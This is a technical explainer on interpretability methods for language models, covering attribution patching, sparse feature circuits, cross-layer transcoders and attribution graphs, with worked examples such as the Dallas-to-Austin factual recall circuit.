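Correcting every component takes time, so Zhang and Wang also compute a reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In one GPT-2 example, a head from the known indirect object circuit ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of all components. The flagged components included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

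In the min(1, 2x) example, their rule would flag the component because it treats a zero estimate as unreliable. But the one-step correction would add nothing, because the metric is flat around x = 1 and its curvature there is also zero. Five steps would bring the estimate to −0.8. Their theory assumes a smooth metric, so it doesn't cover this example, but a smooth function that is almost flat at the clean value causes much the same trouble.

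Another way to correct the estimates is to measure a few effects exactly and see how far off attribution patching was. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) does this with a method called Guided-AP. On a single prompt, the method measures the exact effects of patching 256 neurons per layer. It picks some of these neurons from across high and low scores, and uses their median error to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. It uses the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

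A fair baseline for Guided-AP uses the same computing time to measure the largest estimated effects exactly, without any correction. Against that baseline, Guided-AP lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on indirect objects, 26% on facts and 20% on subject-verb agreement. It lowered the error by 11% to 24% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 14% to 18% in a 32-billion-parameter one. In Gemma, however, both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction mostly improves the estimates for components with smaller effects, so it adds little for a researcher who wants only the main causes.

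Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues learned the typical error of individual attention heads from earlier prompts and used it to correct each head's average effect on new prompts. This cut the error on factual completion by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but raised the error on indirect objects by 52% in one of them. They had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and those prompts may not have been typical.

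Both 2026 methods are designed to reproduce the result of exact patching. If exact patching misses a variable because the contrasting prompt hides it or a backup head compensates for it, even a perfect estimate will miss it.

### Scoring features instead of heads

A high score for an attention head gives a location, and someone still has to work out what the head computes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the scores to dictionary features, which people can often read. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Features rebuild an activation $x$ only approximately, so the researchers kept the leftover error $\epsilon$ as a term of its own, alongside the feature directions $v_i$, their strengths $f_i$ and a constant $b$:

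$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

This sum equals the original activation exactly, so substituting it leaves the model's output unchanged and lets researchers patch each $f_i$. The gradient with respect to $f_i$ is $v_i \cdot \nabla_x m$, so the usual forward and backward passes can score tens of thousands of features at once. Simple attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps. They scored connections between features in a similar way. Attribution graphs, a later method, instead trace effects through a replacement model in which those effects are linear.

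The main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet". In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete". The circuit contained features that detect the number of the main subject and others that detect the boundary of a phrase or clause attached to it. The boundary features help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where other features promote a singular or plural verb. Sentences with a prepositional phrase used much of the same circuit. Marks and colleagues didn't have to specify any of these variables before the search, although a linguist could have trained probes for all of them.

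Averaged over four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates how well the features do, because error terms can hold a lot of information that nobody has interpreted, and removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The relative-clause circuit that Marks and colleagues examined in detail had 86 nodes and reproduced only 21% of the model's performance. Researchers disagree about how badly neurons do, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that relatively few are needed.

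Marks and colleagues also ran the search on thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had picked out of ordinary text. In one cluster, the model continued sequences such as "A3 … A" with "4". This had looked like a single mechanism from the outputs alone, but the circuit combined a feature that copies the earlier "3" with another that moves to the next number.

### Removing a cue without labels for it

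Marks and colleagues then used the features to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, was meant to distinguish professors from nurses based on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

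The circuit behind the classifier's decisions contained 67 features. This experiment had no contrasting prompt, so the scores estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. The researchers looked at the passages that activated each feature most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and switched those 55 off. They also tried training the edited classifier further on the original, one-sided data.

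| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

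The gender column measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is chance. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups. After editing and further training, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the researchers edited it without such data. They couldn't do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, the results were much worse.

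The procedure needs no labels for the unwanted cue, and in principle the person judging the features doesn't need to know what the cue is. In this experiment, the judges were the researchers who had built the gender cue into the data. A harder test would use a less obvious cue and judges who didn't know what was wrong with the classifier.

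## How is an attribution graph built and read?

Marks and colleagues estimated the connections between features from gradients, so those connections can be wrong in the same ways as attribution patching. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) computed exact connections using a modified copy of the model in which features affect one another linearly. They used these connections to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes include the features active on that prompt, and its edges measure how much each node contributed to later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The connections are exact only in the copy, so researchers still have to check conclusions from a graph against the original model.

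### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe the activations at one place in the model. To find how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through the layer's neurons, whose response to one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole layer. Each of its features adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by the feature's activation.

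In a per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of the layer it reads from. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder, with one row per feature. JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves larger values alone, so with a threshold of 1, a value of 0.7 becomes 0 and a value of 1.5 stays 1.5. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP output at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

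$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Each decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains what the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. In a model with ten layers, a feature in layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \right\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

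The left-hand loss is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the true MLP output $y^\ell$. The other loss penalizes active features, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The penalty multiplies each activation by the size of the feature's decoder vectors, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This favors solutions that use few features.

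Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average of 88 features were active on each token in the largest transcoder for the research model, and 235 in the largest for Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1, and the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break them. But the per-layer graph also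 had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

### Making the copy match on one prompt

Putting the transcoder's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs gives the replacement model. It is a rough copy, since even with the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model it picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, save its activations, and make these changes:

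1. They replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction plus, as Marks and colleagues did, an error term for whatever it missed at that layer and token.
2. They fix every attention head's weights over the token positions at the values from the saved run.
3. They fix the divisors in the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it.

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with random weights would match just as well, with the error terms supplying nearly everything. The quality of an explanation therefore depends partly on how little of the output comes from the error terms. Two scores described below measure this.

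### What freezing makes exact

Attention is complicated mainly because the weights over positions depend on the activations. Once the weights are fixed, a head that gives 0.9 of its attention to "Dallas" multiplies the activations at that position by 0.9 and by a fixed matrix, then adds the result to the residual stream. Normalisation with a fixed divisor is also multiplication. The only nonlinear step left between two features is the later feature's threshold.

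The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source feature writes its decoder vectors into the stream at its own layer $\ell_s$ and at each layer before the target's layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps what it wrote at layer $\ell$ to the target's input, along every path through the stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's encoder vector then measures how much of it the target reads. Tokens and error terms are also nodes, and their edges use the token's or error term's own vector in place of a feature's activation and decoders.

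The edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold, apart from any constant bias:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose two features feed into a target feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.3 to the target, and a feature that promotes capital cities has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5. Each edge is the activation times the weight, so the edges are 1.5 and 1.0. If there are no others, the target's value is 2.5, and 60% of it comes from "Texas". Researchers calculate such edges by running a backward pass from the target with the gradient blocked at every nonlinear step. One pass gives all the edges into one target, so the computation grows with the number of active features, whereas attribution patching needs three passes in total.

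Attribution patching gives an approximate answer about the original model, whereas an edge in an attribution graph gives an exact answer about the local replacement model. Applying that answer to the original model is still an approximation, because it assumes the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Changing the "Texas" feature in the original model might also change where later heads attend and how much the normalisation steps rescale the stream, and the edges leave out both effects. A graph therefore shows which information attention moved between words but not why, which on some prompts is what a researcher most wants to know.

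### Measuring influence over whole paths

A feature may have a weak direct edge to the output and still matter a great deal through other features. To include every path, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

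$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because information only moves forward through the model, so no path can loop. If the graph includes several candidate outputs, a node's influence is its average influence on their logits, weighted by their probabilities.

Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and suppose the graph traces only the logit for "Austin". The normalised weights in this small graph are invented:

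| Node | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Logit for "Austin" | 0.6 from "say Austin", 0.2 from "Texas", 0.2 from error |
| "Say Austin" | 0.6 from "Texas", 0.4 from "say a capital" |
| "Texas" | 0.8 from the token "Dallas", 0.2 from error |
| "Say a capital" | 1.0 from the token "capital" |

"Texas" reaches the logit directly with strength 0.2 and through "say Austin" with strength 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its influence is 0.56. The influence of "say a capital" is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the token "capital" has the same influence because it is the only input to that feature. The token "Dallas" has an influence of 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.448. Error reaches the logit directly with strength 0.2 and through "Texas" with strength 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.112, so its influence is 0.312.

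The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. In this graph it is 0.448 + 0.24 = 0.688. Equivalently, a random walk that starts at the logit and moves backward, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its weight, ends at a token 68.8% of the time and at an error node 31.2% of the time. Error nodes have no inputs, so the graph can't explain where their influence comes from.

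The completeness score penalizes errors less. It is the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged across nodes and weighted by their influence. Counting the logit as 1, the nodes with inputs have a total weight of 1 + 0.6 + 0.56 + 0.24 = 2.4. Errors account for 0.2 + 0.112 = 0.312 of this, so the score is 1 − 0.312/2.4 = 0.87. "Say Austin" counts as fully explained because both of its inputs are features, even though one of them, "Texas", is partly unexplained.

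Because the calculation uses absolute values, influence measures only how strongly a node affects the output. If a node receives edges of +2 and −1, the normalised weights are 0.67 and 0.33, which no longer show that the two inputs oppose each other. A reader has to go back to the original edges to see whether a feature supports or suppresses the answer.

### Pruning

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. Then they score each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. For long prompts,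 they save time by building only part of the graph, starting at the output and repeatedly tracing back from whichever nodes have the most influence so far.

Both thresholds are arbitrary, and strict ones can remove a real part of the mechanism. With a node threshold of 70%, the invented Dallas graph would keep "say Austin", "Texas" and the token "Dallas", which together have 67% of the influence. It would lose the feature for saying a capital, so it would no longer show why the model names a capital rather than another city in Texas.

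Removed nodes count as error when a pruned graph is scored, so the scores show how much the simplification leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for an acronym prompt, at several thresholds. Keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while keeping 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 70% left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. Many pruned graphs are much larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

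### Naming features and grouping them

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and from those to features that promote "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym and make the model more likely to write one. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it changes where attention heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

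Researchers name these features much as Marks and colleagues did, but they can also look at a feature's neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers often respond to one word and those in late layers often promote one word, so both are relatively easy to name, while features in the middle layers are harder. Ameisen and colleagues started with automatic labels but found human labels more reliable, though people also make mistakes. In arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that a feature they had labelled as representing any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

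Several features often play the same role in a graph. Three of those active on "Digital" respond to the word in different spellings and contexts, but on this prompt only its first letter, D, matters. The researchers combine such features into a supernode, which they treat as one variable. Grouping is necessary partly because large dictionaries divide concepts finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

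A supernode's label can make the features in it seem more uniform than they are. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the researchers put into the "Michael Jordan" supernode a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They included it because it was active on his name in this prompt, but the finished diagram shows only the supernode's label.

Features appear in a prompt's graph because they were active and influenced the output, so nobody has to propose "Texas", or a feature that promotes a particular letter in the second position of an acronym, for it to be included. A person then decides what each feature means, which features belong together, and which to include in the simplified diagram. The diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* deliberately leave out parts that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise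 a maths problem. A strange variable might also go unnoticed in the full graph because nobody can interpret it, or because someone has given it a familiar name.

### Checking a path in the original model

A graph suggests hypotheses, such as that feature A activates feature B, which makes a certain word more likely. To test one, Ameisen and colleagues change the activation of a feature or supernode in the original model and see how later features and the output change. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding the change at each one as the model runs could count the same effect twice. They therefore choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs there should be after the change, hold them at those values, and let the model compute the rest as usual.

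In the acronym example, multiplying the activations of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode by −1 weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicts. Multiplying the supernode that promotes A as the second letter by −1 barely changed the output, partly because that supernode contains only one feature, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. The researchers often have to use negative values because setting a feature to zero may not be enough to change the answer. They think this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

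Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. If the graph has a strong edge between A and B, suppressing A nearly always reduces B, because the edge comes from the fixed weights between the two features and the researchers keep attention frozen during the test. Checking whether the change then affects C and the output as the graph predicts provides the useful evidence, because those effects have to pass through the original model's MLP layers.

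### From one prompt to many

Part of an edge's weight comes from the direct path through the residual stream, and this part is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these fixed weights virtual weights. A researcher could in principle use them to draw a single map of how all the features interact, but many of the weights are misleading. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

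They got a more readable list by multiplying each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how active the source $i$ usually is when the target $j$ is active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large amount of text. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero, however large $V_{ij}$ is. This removes accidental connections, but it also removes real ones in which one feature always switches another off. Most published findings therefore come from graphs for individual prompts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that nobody yet knows how to combine many of these graphs into one account of how a model does a task.

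### Grouping features automatically

An experienced person takes about two hours to read a graph, according to a figure cited in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to a few related prompts. They presented an early version in a November 2025 post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*.

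One method of grouping features into supernodes first asks a language model to pick out the main concepts in the original prompt and write four or five new prompts about them. It then records where each feature is most active on the new prompts and uses fixed rules to give it one of four roles: detecting a particular word, responding to a family of related words, representing a relation, or promoting an upcoming word. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph was active on "is", but on the new prompts it was most active on "the" immediately before "capital", so the method labels it as promoting "capital" rather than detecting "is". The method then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode.

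On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated graph scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 features, and including more features tends to raise both scores.

Interventions allow a fairer comparison between the automatic and human feature groups. On the corresponding prompts for 49 other states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for each state and boosted those for Dallas, Texas, and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin in 40 of 49 cases with the automatic groups and in 38 with the human ones. Boosting the most influential features regardless of their labels worked in at most 6 cases, and boosting random features never worked. The human annotation covered only the Dallas graph, so both versions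 used automatic groups to suppress the other state's features.

They repeated the test with all pairs of states and in three other domains:

| Domain | Pairs | Answer switched, grouped features | Answer switched, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

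The figures for grouped features are close to a best case, because for each pair the researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. They also made several attempts with random features, using the same search over strengths, so the gap between grouped and random features still shows that the groups contain features the model uses to choose the answer.

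This kind of automation is less suited to finding unanticipated variables, because it builds its test prompts from concepts that a language model identifies in the original prompt and names groups after words in those prompts. On the Dallas graph, it left 724 features outside the eight groups. If one of them represented something unexpected in a question about capitals, the method would probably not give it a useful name.

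### What it costs and who can do it

Most of the expense is in training the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, reported an actual run on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. All three are for cross-layer transcoders, and the last column is in hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres:

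| Model | Features | Training text | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion tokens | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion tokens | 3,844 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (actual run) | 1 million | 300 million tokens | 136 |

The decoders take up much of the memory. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and each layer in this run had 65,536 features. If every feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, the decoders contain about 18 billion weights, compared with about one billion in the model itself. CLT-Forge, an open-source library first released in March 2026, splits the features across several processors to reduce the memory each one needs.

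Training also requires the model's activations on all the text, which would have filled about 20 terabytes in this run. CLT-Forge stores them at lower precision and compresses them to about 4 terabytes, although the lower precision introduces a 12.5% error in the stored values. Per-layer transcoders have far fewer decoder weights for the same number of features, but they need more features to perform equally well. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders performed better on some measures and about equally on others.

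Using a finished dictionary takes much less computation than training one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the free library circuit-tracer in May 2025. The library builds graphs, displays them, and runs interventions. For Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory, which some free cloud services provide. For larger models, they recommend up to 40 gigabytes. The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. People who don't program can make graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

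The choice of models depends on which dictionaries somebody has trained and published. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, listed open cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B in August 2025. Hanna and colleagues had per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the list on *circuit-tracer*'s PyPI page has since grown to include Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion. Outsiders can't trace the largest commercial models, because tracing requires access to a model's weights and activations. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool that traces attention patterns as well as features, which addresses one of the main gaps in the standard graphs.

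### Graphs without a dictionary

A researcher can avoid training a dictionary by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. Neurons reproduce the MLP output exactly, so the graph needs no error nodes. But far more neurons than dictionary features are active at once, and most neurons are polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues tried neurons as a baseline, ignoring those below a chosen activation. They found that both kinds of transcoder did better on every measure they used, though they expect neuron graphs to be useful too.

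ADAG, a library from the research organisation Transluce, traces neurons in Llama and Qwen models over a set of prompts. It clusters neurons that activate and contribute in similar patterns, then automatically describes each cluster based on what activates it and how it affects the output. Because it forms the clusters before describing them, it doesn't depend on a list of concepts taken from the prompt. This makes it better suited to finding variables nobody had thought of, provided the descriptions are accurate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* claims that relatively few neurons are needed. If that holds widely, there is much less reason to train transcoders for this purpose.

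### Models that read or produce images

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built graphs for Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text as input. They trained a transcoder for each of its 34 layers on a mixture of text, captioned images and questions about images. Edges work as they do for text, but features are harder to name because the model turns each image into 256 vectors that people can't read like words. The researchers used heat maps of where the model's image encoder was attending, and people grouped the features by hand. The researchers ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place and judged the results by inspection, so those tests are weaker evidence about the original model than tests run directly on it.

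In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1, which generates images from text. FLUX.1 starts with random noise and removes it in steps, and the version they mainly studied uses four. The same layers run at every step but receive different kinds of input, so the researchers also gave each transcoder the step number. Because an image model has no next-token logit to trace back from, each graph explains one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one layer, position and step.

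This weakens the link to behaviour, because a person first has to choose a feature by browsing the dictionary or comparing prompts. Mazur and colleagues looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested something they could test. Each graph took up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one H100. A typical graph for a feature in the image part of the model had around 10,000 nodes, which they reduced to about 1,000 by combining all the positions where the same feature was active.

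They then changed features while the model was generating an image and compared the finished pictures. In ten of these experiments, the judges didn't know which picture had been altered. In one case, they tried to stop the model from giving an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they tended to be active with the target.

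## What has tracing found in factual recall, arithmetic and counting?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at 98% probability. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both a two-step route through "Texas" and a direct shortcut. Anyone would expect the "Texas" variable, so this case mainly shows that tracing can confirm a good guess. Graphs for addition contained variables that fewer people would have guessed, and a study of how the same model counts characters found that it represents a familiar quantity in an unusual format.

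### From Dallas to Austin

The real graph has the same main parts as the invented one in the previous section. Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features related to Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then raise the logit for "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features, which promote that particular word. The shortcut is an edge from "Dallas" straight to the "say Austin" features.

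Each feature in the "Texas" group responds to a more specific context connected with the state. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because they seem to represent Texas in general on this prompt. The "say Austin" group includes a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas, because that feature's main effect on this prompt is to promote the word "Austin".

To check the graph against the original model, the researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by −2. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model stopped answering with capitals. These results fit the graph, in which the state and the need to name a capital are separate variables.

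If "Texas" really is a step on the way to the answer, replacing it with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with features from prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki:

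| Replacement for "Texas" | Strength of the new features | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Features for places that aren't US states needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt activates. Perhaps more surprisingly, they still work even though the prompt asks about a state. The later steps can evidently use a country or an empire in place of a state.

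The swaps are good evidence that the model uses "Texas", but they don't show how much the shortcut usually contributes. The shortcut was still present during each swap because "Dallas" was still active. But the researchers had also pushed the "Texas" features to negative values, which probably suppresses "Austin" more than just removing "Texas" would. The shortcut might therefore contribute a fair amount in an ordinary run and still be overridden by a strong intervention.

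### Earlier studies and later replications

Researchers had been asking for some time whether models reason in hidden steps, as in the 2024 paper *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* A hop is one step from a fact to the next. Lindsey and colleagues summarise the earlier work as finding real multi-step reasoning, to a degree that depends on the context.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They found that the model identifies the bridge entity in its early layers and takes the second step only in later layers.

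This order suggests why a model might fail on a combined question even if it can answer both halves separately. Suppose it identifies Lennon in layer 15, but only layers 8 to 12 can retrieve his wife's name. The model has already passed those layers by the time "Lennon" is available. Biran and colleagues propose that some failures could happen this way. Their account concerns where a known variable appears and what the model can still do with it from there, so they didn't need to search for new variables.

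Later work reproduced the Dallas result in an open model. Hanna and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B and labelled the graph by hand. They found "Texas" features at the word "Dallas" and "California" features in the corresponding graph for Oakland. On a prompt about Dallas, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and the "California" features by 10, only in layers 16 to 21. Before this change, "Austin" was the most likely next token at 44%. Afterwards, "Sacramento" led with 30% and "Austin" had fallen to 9%.

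The effect is weaker than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the intervention was stronger. Gemma also gave the answer a lower probability to begin with. Birardi and Paulo's experiments on the same model, described in the previous section, extend the result to nearly all the other states, so Dallas is probably not an exception.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces the same kind of question through the model's own neurons, without a transcoder. Small sets of neurons encoded the step from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Both graphs above depend on a transcoder, which might have found a "Texas" variable because it learned to divide activations into readable concepts. Since the step also appears in the neurons, it doesn't seem to be a product of the transcoder.

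"Texas" is still not an unanticipated variable, because its content is in the question itself. The word "Dallas" and the end of the prompt are the first places to look for it. The experiments also revealed no unusual format.

The case serves as a positive control, because a tracing method that failed to find "Texas" would be hard to trust on anything else. Success is less informative, because the people who labelled the features knew what they were looking for. They had a reason to group several loosely related features under "Texas", and they could test the group by swapping in another state. With an unexpected variable, they would have no ready-made label, and it might not be obvious what to swap in.

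### The same fact in several languages

Researchers can also easily vary one thing at a time by asking the same factual question in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts such as "The capital of Peru is" and "The chemical symbol for gold is" with their French and Chinese translations. In each case, some important features were active in all three languages. For the Peru prompt, these included features for Peru, for capitals and for saying "Lima". The shared features made up 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes in each graph, but 10% to 58% of the paths went through them.

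Hanna and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma-2-2B. The model normally completes the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto" ("basketball"). The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual values, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The continuation was still about basketball, though Jordan never played for the Celtics.

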